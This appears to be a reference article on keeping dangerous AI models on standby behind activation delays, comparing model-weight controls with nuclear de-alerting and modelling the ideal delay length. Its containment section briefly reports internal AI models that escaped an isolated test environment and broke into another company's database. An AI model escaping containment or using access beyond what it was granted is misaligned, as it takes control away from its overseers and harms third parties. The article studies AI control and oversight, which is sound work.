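# Standby states and activation delays for dangerous AI systems

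## What standby states and activation delays are

A standby state is a condition in which an AI system remains available to its owner but cannot act until people complete a defined series of steps. An activation delay is the minimum time between a request to activate the system and the moment it can act. With both in place, the owner of a dangerous AI system can keep it switched off or sealed, and anyone who wants to reactivate it must wait a set time and pass a series of checks. The proposals for doing this have no single founding text. They draw on nuclear de-alerting (which lengthens the time a country needs to launch its weapons), controls on AI chips and on the files that hold AI models, drafts of AI treaties, and what AI companies have done since early 2026.

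The need for a standby state arises when a company has trained a model it considers too dangerous to run freely and must decide what to do with it. The company could let only its own staff use the model, leave it switched off on the company's computers, lock it in a vault, or delete it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, have both been in roughly this position in 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, a summary of reporting by the news site Axios, many of their employees think the companies' unreleased models are too powerful to release safely, and the debate now includes whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. To see why, it helps to know what a model physically is and what happens when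 one runs.

### What there is to lock

An AI model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model does well at its tasks. The finished weights are stored as files, which people can copy, move, encrypt or erase. The files do nothing until an operator loads the weights into the memory of enough chips and starts the software that passes inputs to the model and returns its outputs. Running the model this way is called inference. An AI agent runs inference in a loop, in which software carries out the model's outputs as commands, such as running a program or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model.

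Standby works because a model's files can be stored without being run. A model that is not running cannot plan, persuade anyone or look for a way to escape containment. The remaining danger is that it gets started, which could be done by an employee in a hurry, a thief with a copy or another AI system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes set-ups inside AI companies in which one system decides which others to invoke.

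A *stage gate* is a point in the activation sequence where people must wait for a set time, for specified evidence, or for both before continuing. A *stand-down* is the return of a running system to standby, and *stand-down time* is how long this takes.

A system on standby must be unable to act, so a model that answers even one tester's questions is not on standby. The steps for activating it must also exist in advance. A model that is off because nobody needs it today, and that any engineer can start with one command, is merely idle. An activation delay is a minimum, so for any given person it is only as long as the fastest way to start the system with the access they have. If company rules call for a three-day wait but one administrator has a password that starts the model in ten minutes, the delay for that administrator is ten minutes.

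### A ladder of conditions

A company can keep a model in several states, ordered roughly by readiness, from already running to needing to be trained again. The times below are illustrative estimates that assume a large company with chips available and no additional required waiting period.

| Condition of the model | What must happen before it can act | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|
| It runs, with tools | Nothing; it is acting already | None |
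| It runs for a few testers, without tools | An administrator admits more users and connects the tools | Minutes |
| Its weights sit on the company's cluster, and nothing runs | An operator claims chips, loads the weights and starts the inference software | Minutes to hours |
| Its weights sit encrypted and offline, with the key divided among several people | Enough keyholders agree and combine their parts; staff decrypt the weights, move them to a cluster and load them | Days |
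| Its weights no longer exist, but the training recipe does | The company finds the chips, repeats the training and tests the result | Months |

The first three conditions differ less than they seem to. A model that is on the cluster but fully switched off may be a few minutes from full operation, and whether it counts as on standby depends on what obstacles the company has set up for the operator. If the weights are encrypted, most of the delay comes from waiting for the keyholders to do their part. Keyholders in the same building could finish in an hour, so a company that wants a dependable delay of several days has to build one in. If the weights are gone, the delay is the time needed to train the model again, which nobody can waive.

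*Deployment Corrections* (2023) sets out a similar ladder of responses to incidents with AI models already in use. It starts with mild restrictions, such as blocking individual users or capping the number of prompts, then moves through limits on tools and autonomy to several kinds of shutdown. A company can pull the model from the market, cut power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, decommission it (which may include deleting data or physically destroying hardware), or forbid redeployment until an independent review approves. The framework sorts these measures by what they take away and doesn't give the time needed to reverse them. Standby states should be compared by that time, which can produce a different order. For example, cutting the power sounds drastic but may be reversible in minutes.

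### Time gates and evidence gates

A time gate opens after a set period, regardless of what anyone has learned by then, whereas an evidence gate stays closed until specified findings are available.

If a timer is the only safeguard, a sound model and a treacherous one will both go live after thirty days, even if nobody has examined either. The delay does give people time to discover mistakes. A manager may see an unauthorised request, an employee may notice that someone has used a stolen password, or the alarming report that prompted the request may turn out to be wrong.

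Requiring only evidence does not guarantee this extra time. Staff who want a model running the same day can test it in an afternoon, accept weak results, and finish before anyone else hears about it. Some faults also take time to appear. If a model misbehaves about once in several days of continuous work, an hour of testing will probably miss it, however good the test.

Most serious schemes therefore need both a fixed wait and an evidence requirement, and how they combine the two matters. Let *d* be the fixed wait and *e* the time until the evidence is complete, both counted from the request. If both conditions must be met and the two processes run side by side, the model can act after max(*d*, *e*). With a three-day wait, the model is activated on day three if the evidence takes two hours, and on day eight if it takes eight days. If the evidence never arrives, the model never starts. Requiring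 only one of the two conditions protects against very little, because the model can act after min(*d*, *e*), and a reviewer who has reached no conclusion by day three has in effect approved the request.

A gate can combine a fixed delay with a review of evidence, or it can depend on evidence alone. Anthropic combined the two for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. It kept the model out of its internal agentic tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen checks for research leadership to review. The model kept running for a small testing group throughout, so this gate did not involve a standby state. The ban on redeployment in *Deployment Corrections* depends on evidence alone, since it lasts until the independent reviewers are satisfied.

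### How standby differs from its neighbours

Standby applies to a dangerous system that already exists, while a ban on development is meant to prevent such a system from being built. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most capable AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. Companies would still have finished models on their disks during a Halt, and standby is one option for handling them. Pausing training also delays the next model without affecting those already trained. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in August 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, but this left its existing models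 in place.

Staged public release concerns which outsiders may use a model and when, and a company can do it without ever switching the model off. In 2019 OpenAI declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but released it later that year, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* In September 2026 the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

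Unlike an activation delay, an emergency off switch has to work fast. *Deployment Corrections* compares emergency shutdown of an AI model to the rapid shutdown of nuclear reactors and the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges, both of which interrupt a failure before it becomes a catastrophe. Its framework allows for automatic triggers for failures too quick for a person to catch. An off switch can put a system into standby, but it does not keep it there. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean something much larger, the technical, legal and institutional machinery with which a legitimate authority could halt dangerous AI worldwide, perhaps at several levels of severity. They leave open how to balance costly false alarms against halts that come too late.

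Of the measures related to standby, containment is the easiest to confuse with it, because both involve locks. A contained model runs inside an enclosure that limits what its outputs can reach, so it can test the enclosure from inside. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that internal models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database of another company, Hugging Face, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported. A model on standby isn't running, so its locks have to withstand people, and perhaps other AI systems, but not the model itself. This is the main safety argument for standby over containment. The drawback is that a model on standby does no useful work.

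### Three hard cases

Anthropic's "Model 2" is in internal deployment rather than on standby, even though the company does not plan to release it and it appears to be more powerful than the models customers can use. Anthropic's staff use it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it functions and performs tasks. They add that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, sometimes with permission to change code or launch training runs. A model that no customer has used can thus be at the top of the ladder, and it may stay there. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to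 use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole service period.

The second case is a model whose owner has deleted the weights but kept the training recipe. This case belongs on the ladder because the company can train a similar model in a roughly predictable time, though it isn't strictly standby, since the system no longer exists. The retraining time shrinks as chips get faster and training methods improve, so a company that put itself six months away from a dangerous model this year may later be two months away without having done anything. Retraining also produces new weights, which may behave differently from the old ones, so evidence about the deleted model only partly applies to the new one.

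A developer can also keep a model running with one dangerous ability disabled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two have the same weights. Fable 5, the version for general use, comes with classifiers, which are programs that watch for requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When one triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The model as a whole is not on standby, and somebody uses even the cyber ability every day, though one could say that this ability is on standby for an ordinary customer, who would have to pass vetting to reach it. The block also differs from having no process running, because people can keep trying to break it for as long as the model is live. Anthropic judges its cyber safeguards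 extremely difficult but not impossible to break. It seems better to call this a restriction on use, and to describe an ability as on standby only where everyone, including the company's own staff, must pass defined steps before using it.

### Readiness, accident risk and reversibility

A company keeps a dangerous model on standby, even though deleting the weights and the recipe would be safer, because it may need the model later. One possible use is finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them, which is why Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos. Readiness is how quickly and reliably people can bring a system on standby into use, and reliability is easy to neglect. A sealed model that nobody has started for two years may not start when someone needs it, because engineers have replaced the chips and the one person who understood the software has left.

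Low accident risk means few false activations, which are those that are mistaken, unauthorised or based on wrong information. This goal conflicts with making justified activations reliable, because each additional approval that can stop a bad activation can also stop a good one. Suppose five people must all approve, and each is reachable in an emergency 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one justified activation in four would stall because someone couldn't be reached. Requiring only three of the five to approve would nearly remove that problem, but an impostor or a reckless faction would then have to win over only three people instead of five.

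The third good, reversibility, is the ability to leave standby when there is reason to and to return to it when something goes wrong. Deleting the weights gives up most of the first ability. The second is harder to keep once people rely on a model. *Deployment Corrections* gives two early examples of quick withdrawal. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. The paper raises the concern that companies will hesitate more once customers have built a model into their own products.

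Both senses appear in an episode that OpenAI described in July 2026. During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, staff saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring, tested the new safeguards on a small set of past cases, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company was able to find the problems and pause because the deployment was limited and monitored.

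The two senses can also work against each other. Leaving standby usually means making decrypted copies of the weights, placing them on more machines and giving more people access. To return to standby, the company has to find and erase all those copies. If it misses one on a server, someone can start the model again in minutes, however well the company has sealed the original.

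## How nuclear de-alerting works and what its critics say

Most ideas about standby states come from a long argument over nuclear weapons. For decades, the United States and Russia have kept hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes. Each fears a surprise attack that would destroy its missiles on the ground, so each is prepared to fire after its sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Military planners call this launch on warning. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that the two countries together had about 1,800 warheads on alert.

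The danger is that the warning may be false. Military personnel have three or four minutes to decide whether it is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). According to Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel's *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997), Russian procedures allowed less than 15 minutes to detect the attack, decide what to do and send out the launch order.

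### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, radar crews in northern Russia saw a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. A single missile from an American submarine in those waters could have dropped eight nuclear warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes, so the crews alerted their superiors. President Boris Yeltsin was soon on the phone with his advisers, holding the electronic case used to order a nuclear launch. Nobody had activated the case in an emergency before. The rocket began to look like several missiles when its stages separated.

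After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response, senior officers determined that the rocket was heading far out to sea. It was an American scientific probe sent to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the people who needed it.

*De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, points out that some observers thought the episode showed the system working, because Russia saw a launch, raised its readiness and didn't fire. That is fair, but the officers had only minutes to spare, and a more confusing signal might have taken longer to resolve. If Russian missiles had needed a day's work before launch, Yeltsin could have waited to see whether anything landed.

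### How much delay each measure adds

De-alerting requires physical work between the order to launch and the launch. In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but reversing this took no such work, and crews could reload the coordinates within seconds. A Russian missile launched by accident with no target programmed would even have switched back to its wartime target automatically.

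The delays below come mainly from Blair and colleagues and from Blair's later chapter in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*. The idea of burying silos comes from *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, a paper in the physicist Richard Garwin's archive.

| Measure | What crews must do before launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Reload the target coordinates | Seconds to minutes |
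| Pin safety switches open in missile silos | Enter each silo, pull the pin and close the switch | About a day for most of the force |
| Cover silos with 20 metres of earth | Dig most of it away with heavy machinery | Some hours |
| Disable truck-mounted launchers | Restore the launchers | At least a few hours |
| Keep submarines at sea on modified alert | Remove flood plates from the launch tubes and finish other preparations | About 18 hours |
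| Store warheads in silos or launch tubes next to the missiles | Refit each warhead | Days to weeks |
| Store warheads in depots on land | Bring the warheads back and refit them | Weeks to months |

The time given for safety switches is the time needed to make a force of hundreds of missiles ready. A crew standing beside one silo could make that missile ready much sooner, so a first launch may be possible far sooner than a launch of the whole force.

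Crews can also take out a part that the missile needs in flight. Nunn and Blair (1997), in *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, suggested removing the guidance units from America's MX missiles and storing them inside the silos. Russian experts considered removing the battery that runs the guidance system, or replacing the nose cone with a flat cover that would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying. The added delay depends mostly on where the part is stored. In Bailey and Barish's example, a submarine crew can quickly refit parts kept on board, so the delay is insignificant, but if the parts are ashore, the submarine has to surface or return to port to get them and can no longer hide.

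Removing the warheads delays a launch for longer and is easier to see. The American government preferred this method for missiles due to be scrapped, since satellites could detect the work and reversing it would take weeks. Russian experts objected that their country had too few places to store the warheads safely.

In *Caging the Nuclear Genie* (1997), Stansfield Turner, an admiral and former director of the CIA, proposed a larger plan based on warhead removal, which he called strategic escrow. Salon's *A Pretty Scary Situation* (1997) reported that the American president would order the warheads off 1,000 missiles and invite Russia to post observers at the storage sites. The observers would count the warheads, make sure nobody moved them, and check the missiles for substitutes. The president would then invite Russia to do the same. Salon described the warheads as stored near the missiles,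 but a later Los Angeles Times article (1999) put them at least 200 miles away, which would lengthen the delay by adding a long, conspicuous journey by road or rail. According to Kirkus Reviews (1997), Turner eventually wanted all warheads in internationally supervised storage. The observers would hold no key and could not stop a country from rearming its missiles, but they could warn the other side, which would have as long to respond as it took to move and refit the warheads.

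Interest revived with Global Zero's *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World's Nuclear Force Postures* (2015), produced by a commission under James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded America's nuclear forces. According to Global Zero's summary, the commission wanted the United States and Russia to give up launch on warning and stand their forces down in phases, starting with 20% of them within a year. *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (Deaile and Mauroni, 2015) argued against it. The measures it lists include a lock that would delay a launch by 72 hours.

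### Weapons that countries have already stood down

In late September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers to stand down after decades in which many had been ready to take off within minutes. Crews moved their bombs into storage. Bush also ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II missiles and for the missiles on ten submarines, all due for elimination under a treaty. These steps took only a few days. A week later, Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, and promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness. Over the following months, both countries moved thousands of short-range warheads into central depots. Turner's *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie* takes Bush's order as a model because it didn't have to wait for a treaty.

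Bailey and Barish think this precedent is weaker than it looks. Nobody intended to use the Minuteman IIs again, so they classify that step as deactivation before the missiles were scrapped. They define de-alerting as a step applied to weapons that a country plans to keep. The distinction also matters for AI, because a standby state must be reversible. The bombers still count as de-alerted, even under this stricter definition.

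Kristensen and McKinzie list several other cases in which governments reduced the readiness of their nuclear forces but kept the ability to restore it. The American B-1B bomber lost its nuclear role in 1997, but the Air Force kept a plan to restore it within six months. NATO lengthened the readiness time of its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. Britain announced in 1998 that its patrolling submarine would need days of notice to fire instead of minutes. Other countries had never put their weapons on alert. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that China, India, Pakistan and Israel kept their warheads separate from their missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists included North Korea in a similar list in 2016.

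According to the study, none of these steps proved destabilising. But by 2012 none had been tested in a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the kind of case that worries the critics.

### How likely is a mistaken launch?

The case for de-alerting depends on how likely leaders are to launch because of a false alarm. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate this for the United States and Russia using a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the combinations of events that could cause it. The numbers here are from their preprint, which they say differs significantly from the journal version.

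Their tree follows the steps of the American warning system. When one sensor reports a possible attack, officers hold a conference to examine it. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor confirms the report, a more senior conference follows. Two of these were held in each of three of those years, and none in the other four. Finally, the president hears the evidence and decides whether to launch. No false alarm is known to have reached the president in the United States. The researchers count the Norwegian rocket as the one Russian case.

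The model treats false alarms as random events, with each type *i* arriving at an average rate of *xᵢ* a year. An alarm leads to war only if certain other things also happen, for example if officers pass it up to the leader and the leader decides to fire. If those conditions have probabilities *pᵢⱼ*, the rate of mistaken launches is

*x* = Σᵢ *xᵢ* Πⱼ *pᵢⱼ*

and the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*).

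In the model, a single alarm during a crisis counts as evidence of an attack if officers have not explained it in time. The chance that an alarm remains unexplained is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the number of minutes available and *y* is the average number needed to explain an alarm. If officers need five minutes on average, about 14% of alarms remain unexplained after ten minutes and about 2% after twenty. The formula is a modelling assumption, and the researchers had little data to check it against.

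The model's estimates depend on when leaders might believe a false alarm. If they might believe one at any time, the average estimate is a 2% chance of inadvertent war each year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If they would believe one only during a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. A steady 2% a year would make war more likely than not within 35 years.

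These numbers are very uncertain. The alarm counts were thirty years old, because the American military stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. The chance that a leader would launch is even harder to estimate, because no leader has done it. The researchers start by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjust for the occasions when leaders held back. With one such occasion, this method gives an average of one in three, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. History doesn't narrow the estimates much either, because the 37 years without a mistaken launch that the paper considers are enough to reject, with 95% confidence, only estimates above about 8% a year.

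The model's results on alert levels are more useful than its totals. The arms control analyst Pavel Podvig had suggested that both countries keep their forces off alert most of the time. The researchers tested a simplified version, with forces off alert half the time, and the median risk fell by roughly half, from 0.9% to 0.5%. But they had assumed that a country would never launch on a false alarm while off alert, so the drop follows almost directly from that assumption. They also tested moving both countries' submarines far from each other's coasts, so that their missiles would take longer to arrive. This lowered the median to 0.3% without taking any missiles off alert.

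About half of the average risk comes from crises, even though the two countries are in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time under the model's inputs. Forces that stay off alert in peacetime but go back on alert whenever tension rises would therefore avoid only about half the danger. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, Karas (2001) argues that an accidental war is most likely to start with a false warning during a crisis, and that a crisis might well lead governments to put their weapons back on alert. The model also leaves out any effect of de-alerting on deliberate attacks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the researchers worked, called for research on this effect before anyone recommends either measure.

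### Whether weapons on standby invite attack

The critics' main concern is deliberate attack. Bailey and Barish say the purpose of alert forces is to convince an enemy that it cannot destroy a country's weapons before they are used. If a missile takes a day to make ready, the enemy has that day to destroy it. Storing warheads centrally makes this worse, because an enemy could cripple the country by hitting a few depots with a handful of weapons, where before it would have had to hit hundreds of silos. The enemy might keep those weapons hidden in violation of the agreement, or put its own forces back on alert first.

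Supporters of de-alerting reply that a country can protect some of its weapons by hiding them. Under the plan that Blair and colleagues proposed in 1997, six American submarines with up to 576 warheads would have remained undetectable at sea. Even if they had needed a full day to prepare a launch, they would have been no easier to find. Kristensen and McKinzie calculated that if every missile were off alert and one country attacked the other's silos by surprise, 88 American or 37 Russian silo-based warheads would probably survive. According to calculations with US Defense Department software, 37 warheads exploding over American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties.

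On this point the supporters have the stronger argument, at least for a country with many submarines at sea. Their case was weaker for Russia, which in 1997 usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. Their argument also assumes that the weapons exist to deter an attack. If a government wants to destroy the enemy's missiles before they are launched, de-alerting takes away a capability it values. Kristensen and McKinzie say this aim is also part of American war planning.

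Blair concedes that the critics are right about depots. If both sides keep most of their warheads in a few depots, a country that secretly readies a few weapons can threaten the other's whole stockpile. Blair would not finish moving warheads to depots until inspectors could account for every warhead and all the major nuclear powers had joined. For the nearer term, the chapter suggests spreading the warheads out. Half of America's 450 Minuteman silos would hold missiles without warheads, and the other half would hold the warheads. Putting the warheads back on the missiles would take days to weeks, and an attacker would still have hundreds of targets to hit.

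### Whether the other side can check

De-alerting protects a country only if it can be reasonably sure that its rival is also off alert. Bailey and Barish doubt that a country can verify this. Even constant and intrusive surveillance could hardly confirm the position of a safety switch inside a silo. Warheads are easier to see, but inspectors would have to follow each one from the moment it left its missile, and they could never rule out a hidden stock of duplicates. Inspectors also need access most in a crisis, when the host country is most likely to treat them as spies and shut them out.

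Blair and colleagues thought that random inspections under an existing treaty could verify most of their measures. They also proposed electronic seals that would report by satellite if anyone put a removed part back. The paper on burying silos proposed placing sensors on the heaps of earth to signal continuously that nobody had disturbed the heaps.

These methods could work reasonably well for silos, whose locations are already known. They are much harder to use on weapons protected by concealment. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* found that monitoring a mobile launcher could give away its position, and that monitoring a submarine might be impossible without making it more vulnerable. Supporters' answer to concerns about vulnerability relies on submarines, the weapons a rival is least able to check. A country can tolerate this if its rival's hidden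 force is small and the rest is open to inspection, but it then has to accept that some of the rival's weapons may be ready to fire.

Under Podvig's proposal, each country would take its forces off alert at times the other could not detect, without inspections. An attacker would never know when the other's forces were off alert, so neither side would need to trust the other. The weakness is that one side might secretly learn to detect its rival's alert level, and the rival would lose this protection without knowing it.

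### The race to re-alert

The best-known objection to de-alerting is that a crisis could start a reactivation race, which nuclear writers call a re-alerting race. Suppose two countries have taken their missiles off alert and one sees signs that the other is preparing to launch. It hurries to ready its own missiles, and the other does the same. Whichever country finishes first will briefly be able to destroy weapons that cannot yet fire back, and neither can tell whether the other will launch once its weapons are ready. Bailey and Barish expect countries to prepare for such a race in peacetime by practising and streamlining reactivation, and perhaps by cutting corners on safety.

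A government might also hold back for fear of starting the race, which would leave it with a deterrent it dares not use. Britain saw another problem when it rejected separate storage of its warheads in 1998. If weapons take longer to prepare, a government has to decide whether to start preparing them earlier in a crisis, when it knows less.

Kristensen and McKinzie call the race argument a straw man. Both countries already plan to raise their readiness in a crisis by sending out more submarines and dispersing bombers, and the other side would see much of this. They are right that keeping weapons on alert doesn't prevent a race, but this doesn't show that starting from a lower level of readiness would be safer, since the side that falls behind might have fewer weapons ready to fire back.

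Kristensen and McKinzie give an example in which two countries each have ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, all off alert. One country gets ready first and fires two missiles, aiming two warheads at each enemy silo. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each missile, its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives, with enough warheads for ten cities. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that no sane attacker would accept this risk. That seems right in peacetime, but a leader convinced that the enemy is about to fire may compare that risk with the near certainty of being hit, and a 60% chance of escaping could then look attractive.

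The attack is tempting here because two missiles can destroy ten. If every missile carried only one warhead, the attacker would have to fire twenty missiles to destroy ten, and would need a much bigger arsenal to gain an advantage. The danger of a race therefore depends a good deal on how each country has built its forces, as well as on the length of the delay.

Countries can also take their weapons off alert in stages. Kristensen and McKinzie suggest starting with two thirds of America's Minuteman III missiles and all of Russia's ageing SS-19s, and keeping their warheads in monitored storage. In 2012 this would have left about 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert, so neither country would have been exposed while they learned how to inspect each other. But those warheads could still have been launched on a false alarm.

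Whether either side can shorten its delay in secret also matters. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* observes that countries will never de-alert if one can expect to restore its force while the other's is still off alert. The paper therefore favors putting earth on top of silos, since moving it takes heavy machinery and is easy to watch. Bailey and Barish reply that a country could clear most such obstacles quickly with explosives. That would defeat a delay of a few hours, but probably not one that depends on bringing hundreds of warheads back from distant depots.

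The supporters have a good case if both delays are long and visible. Kristensen and McKinzie say a three-month race is much better than a three-hour one because leaders have time to talk and to find out whether the original alarm was real. If the delays are short, unequal or easy to conceal, the critics' case is stronger. Karas looked for measures that would be verifiable and affordable, leave forces able to survive an attack, give both sides similar re-alerting times and not disturb treaty talks. None convincingly met all these conditions. Karas adds that how strictly to apply them depends on whether one worries more about weakening deterrence or about an accidental launch.

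### Why warheads can be put on standby

All these schemes rely on physical facts about warheads. A warhead is in one place at a time, and removing it from a missile leaves an empty space that an inspector can look for. Inspectors already count warheads on missiles, with covers over the warheads to hide their design. Putting warheads back takes at least as long as removing them, and even Bailey and Barish accept that the work would normally be observable. A warhead can't be copied, so a country that wants a secret spare has to build one or hold one back from the count. A warhead in storage cannot reach a target without a missile or an aircraft.

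Even so, people have to count properly. In 2007, sixteen years after the bombers came off alert, an American B-52 flew across the United States with six nuclear cruise missiles that nobody realised were on board. The Air Force responded by adding a squadron so that one could always concentrate on the nuclear mission. The episode lends some support to the critics' warning that crews lose their skills when weapons stay in storage.

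Model weights also do nothing while in storage, but they have few of the other properties. People can copy them, so an inspector who finds one set sealed in a vault still can't tell how many others exist.

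## How long an activation delay should be

An AI company has to choose how long to delay activation, whereas refitting warheads takes time whether or not anyone wants a delay. The activation delay needs to be long enough for people to catch mistaken activations, but short enough that those who urgently need the system can use it in time.

### A simple model of the trade-off

The model below is a made-up illustration with invented numbers. A company keeps a dangerous AI system on standby and applies the same delay of *d* days to every activation request. False activations begin *f* times a year on average, and each does harm *H* if it goes ahead. While a request waits, someone may find out what is wrong with it and cancel it. This takes *τ* days on average. As in Barrett and colleagues' model of nuclear false alarms, the chance that a false request outlasts the delay is e^(−*d*/*τ*). Real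 urgent needs arise *n* times a year, and each costs *c* for every day of waiting. The expected yearly loss is

*C*(*d*) = *f*·*H*·e^(−*d*/*τ*) + *n*·*c*·*d*

A longer delay reduces the harm from false activations but raises the cost of waiting. Lengthening it is worthwhile as long as the harm prevented per extra day, (*fH*/*τ*)·e^(−*d*/*τ*), is greater than *nc*. The two are equal at

*d*\* = *τ*·ln(*fH*/(*ncτ*))

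If this comes out negative, the best delay is zero.

Let there be one false activation every ten years (*f* = 0.1), doing 1,000 units of harm. Mistakes take two days to surface on average, and there are four urgent needs a year, each costing one unit per day of delay. With no delay, the company loses 100 units a year. The best delay is 2·ln(12.5), or about 5 days. Only 8% of false activations then go through, costing 8 units a year, and waiting costs another 20, so the total is about 28. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

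| Change to the example | Best delay | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 days | 28 |
| A false activation does ten times the harm | 9.7 days | 47 |
| Mistakes surface in 1 day on average | 3.2 days | 17 |
| Mistakes surface in 10 days on average | 9.2 days | 77 |
| Mistakes surface in 25 days on average | None | 100 |
| Waiting cannot reveal half of the false activations | 3.7 days | 73 |
| Each urgent need costs 12.5 units a day | None | 100 |

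The best delay depends on the logarithm of the harm, so a tenfold error in estimating the harm changes the best delay by less than five days. This helps, because nobody can estimate the harm well. As the time mistakes take to surface grows, the best delay at first gets longer, but eventually so few surface each day that waiting isn't worthwhile.

Waiting cannot reveal every mistake. A forged request may look genuine, or a model may have a fault that the planned tests don't detect, as when Anthropic's 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview didn't reveal flaws that appeared later. If half of the false activations are of this kind, they cause 50 units of harm a year however long the company waits. The best delay then falls to 3.7 days, because each day prevents less harm. A delay helps only if people discover mistakes during it, so a company that finds its checks are weak should improve them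 before it lengthens the wait.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) similarly argues that, for AI accidents in general, timely human intervention depends on the time between a system's output and its effect, whether operators can see warning signs, how closely they pay attention, and whether they can correct the problem. A five-day delay does little good if the reviewers have no authority to cancel the request.

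### What the model leaves out

The model treats false activations and urgent needs as if they arrived at random, but an adversary can plan around a delay. Someone who wants to misuse the system can submit a plausible request just before a holiday and hide the damaging evidence until the delay ends. An adversary can also exploit the time when the system is unavailable by choosing an attack that finishes within the delay.

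An adversary may also get hold of a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses a developer that gives selected defenders early access to a dangerous model before releasing it to everyone. Meanwhile adversaries try to steal it, copy its abilities or find a substitute. The head start works only if defenders put their protection in place before the adversaries succeed and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* a year and adversaries succeed at a rate of *λ*, the chance that a head start of *W* years works is

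*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*W*))

Commey's baseline for *λ* is 0.95, which means that adversaries need a little over a year on average. If defenders need six months on average, a one-year head start works about 64% of the time. An unlimited head start would work only about 68% of the time, because one side has usually won the race within a year.

The company's own staff will adapt too. If activation takes five days, they may request it at the first hint of trouble and plan to cancel if the need passes. This shortens the wait when the need is real, but it also starts the countdown on more ill-founded requests. If false requests double in the example, the yearly loss at a five-day delay rises from 28 to 36. The saving on real emergencies may exceed that increase, but the company can no longer assume that each request reflects a considered judgment.

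Finally, using the model requires assigning a value to the harm. For a catastrophe that ends human control over the future, any finite value looks arbitrary. An infinite value makes the formula useless, because if even a small share of false activations is undetectable, the expected loss is infinite at every delay. A regulator could instead set a maximum acceptable risk and work out which delays stay within it.

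### Starting a pause too late

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes this approach to pauses in AI development. Such a pause leaves the lab's current model running, so it is not a standby state, but the paper shows how the value of waiting depends on when the wait begins.

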